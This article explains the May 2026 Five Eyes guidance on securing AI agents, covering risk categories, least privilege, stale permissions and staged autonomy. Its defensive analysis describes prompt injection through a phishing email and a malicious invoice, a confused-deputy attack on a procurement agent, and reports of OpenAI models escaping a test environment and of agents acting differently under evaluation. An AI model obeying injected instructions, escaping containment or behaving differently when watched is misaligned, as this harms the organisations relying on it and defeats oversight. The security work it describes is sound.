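# The Five Eyes guidance on securing agentic AI (May 2026)

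## What was published, by whom, and what an AI agent is

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is a 30-page guidance document on the security of AI agents. An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the document for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and released it on 30 April and 1 May 2026. The agencies write that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence, and that the people who defend those systems need controls suited to the risks agents bring.

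The release date varies by agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) issued a press release on 30 April, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued a bulletin at 9 a.m. Eastern time on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's release page (2026) is also dated 1 May, as is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the release page from New Zealand's NCSC-NZ. Time zones may explain part of the difference, since 1 May begins in Canberra when it is 10 a.m. on 30 April in Washington.

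The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security first published an undated notice, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which referred readers to the joint document. On 21 July it issued its own web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which it modified on 10 September. The wording of this edition differs slightly from the original, with agents to be adopted "cautiously" rather than "with security in mind". Its table of contents doesn't list the original's chapter on future risks or its appendix.

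Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK) wrote a blog post about the guidance, and New Business reprinted the post. The trade press treated the post as separate guidance, as in Infosecurity Magazine's article *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The phrases "start small" and "plan for failure" come from the post, not the joint document.

### The six agencies and the standing of their advice

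The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) for US policymakers and the military, and protects the government's national security systems. CISA is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend the networks of civilian federal departments and advises the owners of critical infrastructure. The other four are the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and NCSC-UK. They do broadly similar work for their own countries, publishing advice, warning of threats and helping organisations through serious incidents. Unlike CISA, each is part of its country's signals intelligence agency. Australia seems to have led the project, since the NSA and the Cyber Centre both describe themselves as joining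 the Australians and the Commonwealth of Australia holds the copyright.

The five countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership that grew out of a British and American agreement just after the Second World War. Most press coverage used that name, though it appears nowhere in the guidance. The agencies did use it on 22 June, when their leaders issued a separate warning about AI and cyber risk, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) reported that statement as the work of an intelligence alliance. The label can mislead when applied to the May guidance. *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic is too wonky for rapid rollout*, an automated summary of a story in The Register, attributes the guidance to "Five Eyes intelligence agencies", but CISA is not an intelligence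 agency, and the document gives defensive advice and contains no intelligence findings.

The guidance is not law either. The agencies "recommend" measures and say what organisations "should" do, but they set no penalties or inspections. The last page carries a disclaimer that the material is general and should not be treated as legal advice, and that neither the Commonwealth of Australia nor the co-authoring agencies accept liability for any loss from relying on it. CISA can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must follow, but it did not use that power here.

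The guidance creates no binding rules, but some of the agencies' language is firmer than that would suggest. In the conclusion, they call strong governance, explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" rather than optional safeguards. CISA told its subscribers to "read and implement" the guidance, while the NSA only encouraged organisations to review it and adopt its measures.

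### The parts of an agent

The agencies define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. In nearly all current products the model is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text, and the guidance deals mainly with LLM-based agents. The agencies list four components besides the LLM: external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A person normally designs and configures the system, which includes setting its goals, deciding what information it may see and choosing the conditions on which it starts to act, which the agencies call triggers. The agent also needs privileges, which are permissions to use particular tools and change particular systems. Some agents can create further agents to handle part of a job, which the agencies call "spawning" sub-agents.

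Suppose an operator gives an agent a goal that the agencies use as an example, to minimise a server's downtime. The operator also sets a trigger, so that the agent starts work whenever a monitoring program reports that the server has stopped responding.

Such a report arrives at three in the morning. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes the report to the LLM with the goal and a list of the available tools. The LLM can only produce text, so it writes a request to read the server's error log. The harness runs the log-reading tool and gives the result to the LLM. The log shows a full disk and an error code that the LLM does not recognize, so it requests a search of the software maker's support pages, an external data source. The agent's memory contains a note that old temporary files filled the same disk a month ago. The LLM now writes a plan to delete the temporary files,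 restart the web service, and then load a page to check that it works. If the log is 100,000 lines long, the agent may spawn a sub-agent to read it and send back a paragraph.

So far the agent has only read things. Its account needs privileges for the deletion and the restart, and if it could only read, the plan would fail at its first step. But if the account can delete anything on the machine, a mistake about which files are temporary could destroy the company's records. The agencies also list metrics among an agent's attributes, meaning measurable indicators the designer uses to judge how well the agent works. The obvious metric here is minutes of downtime.

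A chatbot that only produces text might reach the same diagnosis from the same log, but an engineer would have to paste the log in, read the answer, decide whether to believe it and type the commands. The agencies likewise say that generative AI makes text, images, audio and video for people to use or act on, while agentic AI connects the same kind of model to other software so that it can act by itself. The NSA says generative AI typically requires a human to validate its output, while agents are designed to operate autonomously. This matters more for security than any difference in the model, because the engineer who reads the chatbot's answer is also a safeguard. An agent's designers have removed that safeguard and must deliberately add it back if they want it.

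The definition is unclear about how much human involvement it allows. In one passage the agencies write that agents operate without "continuous" human intervention, and in another that they act without requiring human intervention at all. The first wording fits the rest of the document better, since the agencies also recommend that people approve an agent's high-impact actions. On this reading, an agent that stops to ask permission is still an agent. The definition also covers a single agent working alone, although the law firm Reed Smith describes the guidance as concerned with multiple agents working in concert. The agencies' examples include a calendar bot and an email assistant, so fairly modest office products fall within scope. The agencies set no minimum level of autonomy, so an organisation has to decide for itself whether to count borderline cases, such as a chatbot that can search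 the web but change nothing.

### How the document is laid out

A short chapter of general considerations follows the definitions. Agents inherit the weaknesses of LLMs, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model reads and follows as an instruction. The agencies' example is a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Every tool, data source and memory store gives attackers another way in, and the number of connected parts makes failures harder to contain. Standards and security tools for agents are still immature. The agencies end the chapter by advising organisations to manage these risks within their existing cybersecurity frameworks.

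The next chapter sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, or when an attacker steals or imitates an agent's identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as checking permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, that deceive, or that attackers manipulate.
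- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks concern the difficulty of working out what an agent did, why it did it and who answers for the result.

The document, the NSA's press release and CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* all list accountability as the fifth category. Press accounts that name a different fifth category are mistaken. The categories overlap considerably. Unvetted third-party components appear under both design and structural risks, and prompt injection appears in both the general considerations and the behaviour category.

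The agencies give a hypothetical scenario for each of the five categories, such as a procurement agent whose broad access lets an intruder approve payments. The document describes no real incidents and has no figures on how often agents fail or how organisations configure them. CyberScoop introduced its story by warning that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. The agencies say only that organisations "often" grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. They offer no evidence for that either, though it matches common experience of managing user accounts.

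In the longest chapter, the agencies list recommended practices by stage in an agent's life. The section on each stage opens with a note on who it is for. Developers build agents, vendors sell them and operators run them. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both developer and operator. Each practice count in the table is the number of bullet points under that stage.

| Stage | Mainly for | Topics | Practices |
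|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | What the model reads, human oversight, agent identity, layered defences | 14 |
| Develop | Developers and vendors | Testing, evaluation, input filtering, staged attacks (red teaming), resilience, record-keeping, third-party components | 34 |
| Deploy | Vendors and operators | Anticipating attacks (threat modelling), governance, gradual rollout, safe defaults, limits on actions, isolation | 23 |
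| Operate | Vendors and operators | Monitoring, checking outputs, human approval, performance, privileges | 37 |

The agencies suggest that operators consult the design and development practices when choosing an agent, because a buyer cannot easily add a missing identity system or audit log later. The guidance has four groups of practices, but the NSA's press release lists five because it counts the management of third-party components separately. In the guidance, this is a heading within the development stage. The same section also contains the rule that agents may not change their own privileges and the advice to require human approval for high-stakes actions. Neither has much to do with third parties, so a reader who navigates by the headings could miss both.

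Some coverage of the guidance, including the automated summary of The Register's story, counts 23 risks and more than 100 practices. The guidance lists 108 bulleted practices across its four stages, so the second figure is correct. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* gives a more cautious "dozens". The agencies never state the figure of 23 risks, and the risk chapter has 15 sub-headings under its five categories. Someone may have reached 23 by counting individual risks within the paragraphs.

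Some of the 108 practices also repeat others. The advice to keep persuasive language out of tool descriptions appears under both development and operation, and the advice to give agents minimal access appears in several places. The agencies do not rank the practices by importance or cost. They also do not provide a table matching each risk to the practices against it, so an organisation worried about stolen agent credentials, for example, has to collect the relevant items from several stages.

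The next chapter covers future risks and makes 14 more recommendations for security practitioners and researchers. The agencies ask them to share information about attacks on agents, develop better tests of agent security and study failures that arise from the interaction of components and that inspecting each component alone would miss. The guidance ends with an appendix of 18 prerequisites, ten for design and eight for development, that an organisation should consider before it adopts any agent. Most of them, such as strong authentication, credentials that expire and a tested incident response plan, would also be sound advice for an organisation that doesn't use AI.

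## Which tasks the agencies would give to agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This is their main advice on where to use agents, and it appears in the introduction.

A task has to be both low-risk and non-sensitive, and many tasks are only one of these. If an agent summarises staff medical records, a badly worded summary does little harm, but the records are data that the employer must protect. An agent that restarts a public website handles no confidential data but can take the site down for a day. The limit on access applies to the agent rather than the task, so an agent that only books meeting rooms would still break it by running on an administrator's account.

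The agencies do not define low risk. They come closest when they write that agents can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". NCSC-UK used almost the same words in a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quoted. Errors in repetitive, well-defined tasks are easier to notice, though no less harmful, because staff know what a correct result looks like and have plenty of earlier ones for comparison.

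The agencies also ask organisations to consider other ways of dealing with repetitive work, including cutting back or dropping processes of little value. Suppose a department compiles a weekly summary that nobody reads. An agent could write it, but would need an account, access to several databases and someone to check on it. Cancelling the summary removes the work and avoids the security risk of giving an agent that access. Where the work is worth keeping, a conventional script may be enough. A script follows fixed rules, so it won't follow instructions planted in a document.

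### Classifying an agent's actions

To decide how much freedom an agent should have, the agencies recommend classifying its actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. This is one bullet point among the 108 practices, with no scale or worked example. Impact is the harm an action could do. Likelihood presumably means the chance that the action goes wrong, through the agent's own error or an attacker's interference. Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the result.

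Ordinary risk assessment combines impact and likelihood. Reversibility overlaps with impact, since permanent damage is worse than temporary damage, but it should be considered separately because likelihood is very hard to estimate for an agent. The agencies point out that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, and an attacker can make a rare error happen on demand. Reversibility should count for more when the likelihood is a guess, because an engineer can usually establish in advance whether a backup exists or whether a supplier accepts cancellations.

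In a hypothetical example that is not from the guidance, a water utility is considering an agent for three jobs: drafting the monthly water-quality report, ordering spare parts and changing the speed of a pump.

| Action (invented example) | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the report | Low, as long as an engineer reads it first | Moderate, since an LLM can misstate a figure | Complete until the utility sends it | The agent drafts without supervision |
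| Order parts | Moderate: wasted money, or no spare during a breakdown | Low for routine items, higher if suppliers' emails can influence the agent | Good until the supplier ships | The agent prepares orders, and buys alone only from a fixed list and under a spending cap |
| Change the pump speed | High: low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes, and a surge can burst a main | Unknown | The setting is reversible, but the consequences may not be | The agent recommends and an operator decides |

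The ratings depend on the arrangements around each action. If the utility let the agent send the report straight to the regulator, a wrong figure would become a false official statement, and the job would no longer be low-risk. Reversibility has to cover an action's consequences as well as the command. An operator can restore the pump's old speed in seconds, but that will not repair a burst pipe or recall water that customers have already drunk.

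Ordering parts is the hardest of the three tasks to classify. It's repetitive and well defined, but it involves spending money, and the agencies' warning about excessive access concerns a procurement agent. The utility can avoid some of the difficulty by having the agent fill in the order and a buyer submit it.

Rating actions one at a time can also miss the risk of combining them. The agencies warn that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated, turning a minor error into a major one. A misread vibration figure in the report might lead the same agent to order a new bearing and then slow the pump to protect the old one. The agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them, which would interrupt this chain.

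### Agents near pumps and turbines

For infrastructure, the May guidance refers readers to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The six agencies published the principles on 3 December 2025 with the US Federal Bureau of Investigation and the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies. Both documents are voluntary.

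The principles are more specific than the low-risk rule because they distinguish between parts of a plant. They use the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning, such as a model that spots unusual vibration, typically runs at levels 0 to 3. The nine agencies place LLMs and agents mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

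The nine agencies are blunter about physical safety than the six were in May. They write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They don't rule out AI control of equipment altogether, but they say operators should limit active control without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve an action before it takes effect. This is partly because trouble can escalate before staff notice it, and partly because an AI system may not respond within the strict time limits of industrial control.

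In the principles, the nine agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the system has no standing connection back into the plant. In the invented utility, the control network would send pump readings to the business network every few minutes, and the agent would read them there. If the agent concluded that a pump should run slower, it would submit that recommendation through the utility's normal process for approving changes. An attacker who took over the agent could submit a bad recommendation but could not change the pump's speed directly.

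That arrangement doesn't settle whether the work is sensitive, even for the report. The nine agencies say that network diagrams, asset inventories and safety documents have lasting value to attackers, and they warn that pressure and flow readings can reveal how a site operates. An agent that drafts public reports may need a few of those readings. It has no obvious need for the diagrams, and if it had both, its work would be hard to call non-sensitive.

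The principles also call for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that trigger them. The nine agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode the skills needed for manual control. They advise training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of the machine.

The nine agencies also advise considering simpler solutions first, and give the example of a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and lists what the system must do to qualify. The main risk it names is replacing equipment too early. This example is a much better model for a cautious start than the phrase "low-risk" alone, because the company can tell afterwards whether the project worked.

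### Widening an agent's job in stages

The May guidance has a short section on progressive deployment, which aims to limit risk until operators and users understand what the agent can't do. The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which access and autonomy increase step by step. At first, the operator may confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach, or give it an interface that accepts only a few commands. Graduated autonomy, one part of this approach, gradually increases how much the agent may do before a person has to step in.

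Access and autonomy can grow separately. The utility's ordering agent might start by reading the parts catalogue and suggesting orders that a buyer types in. It could then fill in the orders itself, with the buyer approving each one. Later it might buy routine items up to £200 without approval, while the buyer reviews a sample every week. Letting it order chemicals as well as bearings would widen its access without increasing its autonomy.

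The agencies say that operators should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope, and should reduce its autonomy and access after failures. They don't specify an error rate, trial period or number of successful tasks. Elsewhere in the guidance, they say that unexpected behaviour should automatically restrict the agent's permissions, and that anomalies should lower any trust score the operator keeps for it. Operators should also prioritise reviewing cases in which a guardrail blocked the agent or a person refused its request. The agencies recommend testing agents under changes of model, tools and access, which implies that when the vendor supplies a new model, operators should retest the agent before allowing it the same autonomy and access.

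Promotion is harder to decide than demotion, because a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 faultless orders, the ordering agent could still be getting 3 in 100 wrong. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100 would take about 300 faultless orders. An error rate of 1 in 100 may be acceptable for bearings but is far too high for pump speeds.

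The calculation also depends on future tasks resembling past ones, and an attacker will try to make them different. The agencies add that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. A trial run therefore has to include deliberate attacks and unusual conditions, and even then the operator should promote the agent only to a level where the operator could tolerate its next mistake.

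### A permanent limit or a starting point

In the introduction, the agencies say they want agents kept to low-risk tasks, which fits awkwardly with other parts of the guidance. They open that same introduction by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and CISA told its subscribers much the same.

The conflict is partly explained by the fact that the opening describes what organisations are doing, while the rule is about what they should do. Critical organisations also have non-critical work, and an agent that files maintenance records supports a mission-critical power station in a modest way. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agencies also write of organisations using agents in critical roles that require consistent accuracy, and their hypothetical scenarios involve agents that approve payments, look up customer accounts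 and patch every device in a company. The agencies offer these as warnings, but evidently expect readers to find them familiar.

An organisation that followed the low-risk rule strictly would also seem to have little use for several of the recommended controls. The agencies want several agents to agree before one takes an action with moderate stakes, and want human approval as well when the stakes are high. They recommend short-lived credentials for high-impact actions and separate domains for high-risk agents. Some of these controls make sense as precautions, since an agent with a harmless job may still attempt something harmful. That doesn't explain the advice on high-risk agents, because such an organisation wouldn't have any.

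Many readers treat the limit as a starting point. TechInformed, for instance, reported that organisations should start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy. The guidance supports this reading. In its conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks may follow. In the design chapter, they say that agents approved for low-risk tasks should not be able to progress "autonomously" into higher-risk activities, which leaves room for people to move them there.

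The clearest support came on 24 July, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to OpenAI models breaking out of a test environment. It advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", and to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It also changed "low risk" to "lower-risk", which is a comparison rather than a fixed category. The directorate's wording carries some weight because it seems to have led the work on the guidance, but it was speaking for only one of the six agencies.

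Other evidence supports the stricter reading. The introduction says "only" and sets no end date. On its release page of 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended in a single sentence both deploying agents incrementally and "limiting them to low-risk tasks". NCSC-UK's blog post, as reprinted by New Business, also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks. On this reading, an organisation can expand its use of agents by adding more low-risk tasks or supervising them less closely, without moving on to risky ones.

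The national editions do not settle the matter, and the difference between them seems to be one of tone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's "cautiously" is a little more reserved than the Australian "with security in mind", since a company could keep security in mind and still adopt agents quickly and everywhere. Both editions contain the same sentence about low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian edition still included it, with the word "only", on 21 July, three days before the Australian statement about expanding autonomy.

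The starting-point reading is better overall, because the advice on graduated autonomy would otherwise apply to very little. But it doesn't settle how far an agent's role may eventually expand. That depends largely on whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after an organisation adds safeguards, which the agencies never specify. Changing a pump speed is a high-risk task by itself, but the remaining risk may be small if an operator must approve each change and a mechanical limiter keeps the speed within safe bounds. If the agencies mean the remaining risk, most of the apparent contradictions disappear, but the rule excludes much less than it seems to.

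### Agents in the US armed forces

By the time the guidance appeared, the US Department of War (the administration's name now for the Department of Defense) had already gone beyond the strict reading. The NSA, which co-wrote the guidance and presented it as relevant to the defence sector, is part of that department.

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War set out an AI strategy for the Department of War built around speed. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Two of its seven "pace-setting projects" concern agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and Enterprise Agents covers office work. The memorandum calls for agent development to be secure as well as rapid, but it also calls for new AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public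 release, which leaves little time to re-test an agent every time its model changes. In May, the six agencies set nearly the opposite priorities, putting resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

Tucker (2026) covered the Department of War's Agent Network for Defense One on 28 June, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The department states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This keeps human approval for a high-stakes action, much as the guidance recommends. But the task is still not low-risk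 or non-sensitive, because the agents read defence intelligence and a commander with seconds to spare can consider only the options they present.

Most military agents probably do more routine work. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announces a tool that lets all three million of the department's personnel build agents without coding. Its examples include writing after-action reports, analysing financial data, and turning images that contain controlled unclassified information into memos. Such information is not secret, but the government requires staff to protect it, so even this paperwork may fail the rule's requirement that tasks be non-sensitive.

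The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), reported on 26 June that more than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in its first six months. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that the platform had about half a million "power users" by September. The count of agents doesn't show how many are still in use, or how many can change anything rather than just answer questions.

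US Army Cyber Command provides the closest match to graduated autonomy. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process at a conference in October, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A task force set up in April has built agents for the roles in a cyber protection team, such as network analyst. The agents first operate in a sandbox. People check their work and retrain them, and over time the command lets them into the Army's part of the defence network. Eubank said that the command reduces the guardrails gradually and that none of the agents had yet strayed. He did not describe what an agent must achieve before the command removes a guardrail. The method follows the guidance fairly well, but defending a military network is among the highest-risk tasks in network administration.

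### Whether the limit is too strict

The best argument against the low-risk limit comes from cyber defence. The limit is based on what an agent might do wrong and leaves out the harm that continues without one. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a companion document from the Australian Signals Directorate that refers readers to the May guidance, explains that attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. It suggests AI could run several incident responses in parallel at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. An agent that has to wait for an off-duty analyst is little help if an intruder can cross the network in minutes.

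The companion document also describes a use of AI that the low-risk rule appears to forbid, though the directorate presents it as a good one. A security team gives an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to study the organisation's architecture, user identities and known vulnerabilities and find ways an attacker might combine small flaws. The scenario doesn't call the model an agent, and the model may need only read access, but this information is among the most sensitive an organisation holds.

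Another objection is that the rule leaves agents little worth doing. The agencies want organisations to consider dropping low-value processes, and to keep agents away from anything risky or sensitive. That leaves work that is worth keeping but where a mistake would do little harm. Such work exists, but the savings may not cover the cost of the monitoring and identity systems that the agencies recommend for it. Nobody has defined low risk either, so organisations can rule out nearly every task or none, depending on how cautious they are.

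The main argument for the limit is that agent security is hard to verify. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". If that is even roughly right, most organisations cannot tell a safe agent from one that has not failed yet, so it is sensible to use agents where failure would do little harm. Greater capability doesn't solve this problem. The OpenAI models that prompted the July statement got out of their test environment because they were good at finding alternative routes to a goal. It is also much easier to give an agent more access later than to take access away once several departments depend on it.

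The case for the limit is stronger for a typical company, council or water utility. These organisations rarely have the staff to test agents properly, and they lose little by starting with reports and parts orders. The rule is too blunt for security teams facing fast attacks. The companion document offers them a better one, in which the directorate would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". An engineer can check each condition without estimating how often an agent will be wrong. For example, blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour can meet all three conditions, but wiping a suspected laptop can't because it is irreversible.

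## Limiting an agent's permissions and proving its identity

An agent with a low-risk task can still do serious harm if its account has more access than the task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say it is critical to strictly follow least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task requires. To apply this rule, systems must be able to identify which agent is calling them, so the agencies treat identity as equally important.

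### How the procurement attack works

In the agencies' first scenario, an organisation has an agent manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it reviews those permissions only at launch. The remedy is least privilege. The guidance's appendix asks organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes an agent needs. A procurement agent has to read contracts and may need to approve a £300 paper order from an existing supplier, but it has no obvious need to edit signed contracts or change the supplier's bank details. With those limits, an attacker who took over the agent would mostly be restricted to placing small orders with existing suppliers.

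Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. A payment agent, for instance, might pay any invoice that the procurement agent has approved. Authentication between the agents wouldn't help, because the messages do come from the procurement agent. The recommendation to strictly control what one agent passes to another is more useful. The payment system could match each invoice against a purchase order and a delivery record before paying it.

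The agencies use "scope creep" for access that is wider than the job requires, and they warn that it can spread when one agent trusts another. If agent A fully trusts agent B, whoever controls B can also affect A. The agencies use "privilege compromise" for any case in which an agent has more access than its function needs, so a careless administrator can cause one without any attacker.

An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The agencies don't explain how, but there are two likely routes. If the harness passes the agent's credentials to the tool, the attacker can steal them. Otherwise, the attacker can use the tool's output for prompt injection. Giving the tool its own identity and a narrow credential would block the first route, since a credential stolen from a currency converter, for example, would be of little use. It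 would do little to stop prompt injection, because the agent itself makes the harmful request.

The attacker now alters contracts and approves payments without triggering alerts. The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, so the agent would have no standing right to approve payments and would need a new credential each time. They also recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. If the finance system required a buyer's signature covering the payee and amount for every payment above £1,000, the attacker could not produce a valid order above that limit.

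Finally, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. They correctly record that the procurement agent approved the payments, but they omit who prompted it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. An attacker who hijacked a real buyer's task would still appear under that buyer's name, but an investigator could ask the buyer about the payment and would quickly learn that the buyer had never requested it.

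Of all these controls, narrow permissions at launch would have helped most, because they limit the damage whichever route the attacker takes.

### The confused deputy

The agencies call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone who lacks access tricks a trusted program into using its own access for them. Neither the attacker nor the compromised tool is allowed to approve payments, but the agent is, and the finance system checks only the agent. Every check therefore succeeds without anyone forging an identity or breaking into the finance system.

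The usual remedy is to check the requester's authority as well as the agent's:

*effective permission = what the agent may do ∩ what the requester may do ∩ what the task requires*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must fall within all three sets. In the agencies' example, a calendar bot has access to everyone's meetings. If an intern asks when the chief executive is meeting the lawyers, the bot can look it up with its own access and answer. A calendar server that applied the formula would return only the meetings the intern could already open.

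This works only if the requester's identity reaches the server, and often it doesn't. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without having the password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth builds in assumptions about human users. If it is applied to agents unchanged, the result is either impersonation, where the agent reuses the user's token and looks exactly like the user, or broad keys that never change. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Future*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, described confused-deputy attacks across agents, tools and users on platforms that manage OAuth connections for agent developers.

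The formula gives less protection when the requester is senior. Suppose a finance director's agent reads a malicious invoice and follows an instruction in it. Both the director and the agent may approve payments, so only the limit set by the task still restricts the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that guides a permitted choice from information that expands what the agent may do. For example, if a user lets an agent send a report to a partner company's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice. But a retrieved document that asks the agent to copy in Bob has no authority to add a recipient.

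### Permission that goes stale

The customer-support scenario concerns permissions that are never rechecked. An organisation deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and uses internal tools to look up customer accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use the agent to reach sensitive account-management functions. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents.

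The agencies call such a stored decision a stale "allow". Suppose the agent starts at 8 a.m. on Monday and the permission system confirms that it may manage accounts. At 10 a.m. an administrator withdraws that permission. If the agent checks only at start-up, the withdrawal has no effect until someone restarts the agent, which might be on Friday. Until then, anyone who checked the permission records would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't manage accounts.

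The agencies recommend checking every request through a central policy decision point, a service that decides whether an action is allowed. When the agent asks to read a customer's account, a gateway in front of the account system holds the request and sends the service the agent's identity, the action, the account number and the ticket that prompted the request. The service checks these details against the current policy and returns "allow" or "deny", which the gateway enforces. A sensible policy would let this agent read an account only while the customer has an open ticket, and would never let it change a password.

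The content of the policy matters more than how recently the system checked it. Early in the scenario, nobody knows about the compromise, so nobody has withdrawn the agent's permissions, and a new check will find them still valid. If the policy merely lets the agent manage accounts, the service will keep approving the attacker's requests. It will stop the attack if it also checks whether each account matches a ticket.

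Central checks also add delay, though rarely enough to be a problem. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, 50 tool calls add one second to a task. Outages are harder to handle, because if the policy service fails, the organisation has to stop its agents or let them run unchecked. The agencies advise failing safe, which suggests stopping them. Some organisations will instead store each decision for a minute or so, which brings back the problem of stale permissions, but for a shorter time.

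A system can check every request correctly and still miss a limit that applies to several requests together. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. An agent can also buy twice if a purchase times out and it tries again without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded.

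Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving the item in an indivisible step before buying it, and using the same identifier for every attempt. Software engineers have long used both methods, but an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order or switching tools, so the service may not recognise the second attempt as a repeat. None of the guidance's 108 practices deals with a limit that several agents share.

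### A 15-minute credential against a 90-day one

The agencies want organisations to replace static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They don't give any durations, but a credential that lasts 90 days, for example, is valid for 8,640 times as long as one that lasts 15 minutes.

| If an attacker copies the credential | 15-minute credential | 90-day credential |
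|---|---|---|
| Longest time the attacker can use it | 15 minutes | 90 days |
| Average time left, if the theft happens at a random moment | 7.5 minutes | 45 days |
| Most requests possible, at one per second | 900 | 7,776,000 |
| Chance that a copy in a three-day-old log still works | None | About 97% |

The last row assumes that the agent wrote the credential to the log at a random point in its life and that nobody has cancelled it. This may be the most important row in practice, because people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an attacker may find them long afterwards, as *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns.

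Two breaches involving AI companies show the danger of long-lived credentials. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens connected with Drift, an AI chat agent, to get into more than 700 organisations. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, notes that the tokens were months old. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel published a bulletin about a breach involving a smaller company, Context.ai. According to NHIMG, which publishes research on machine identities, the case shows how an AI app with a long-lived OAuth grant can give attackers a way into a much larger organisation.

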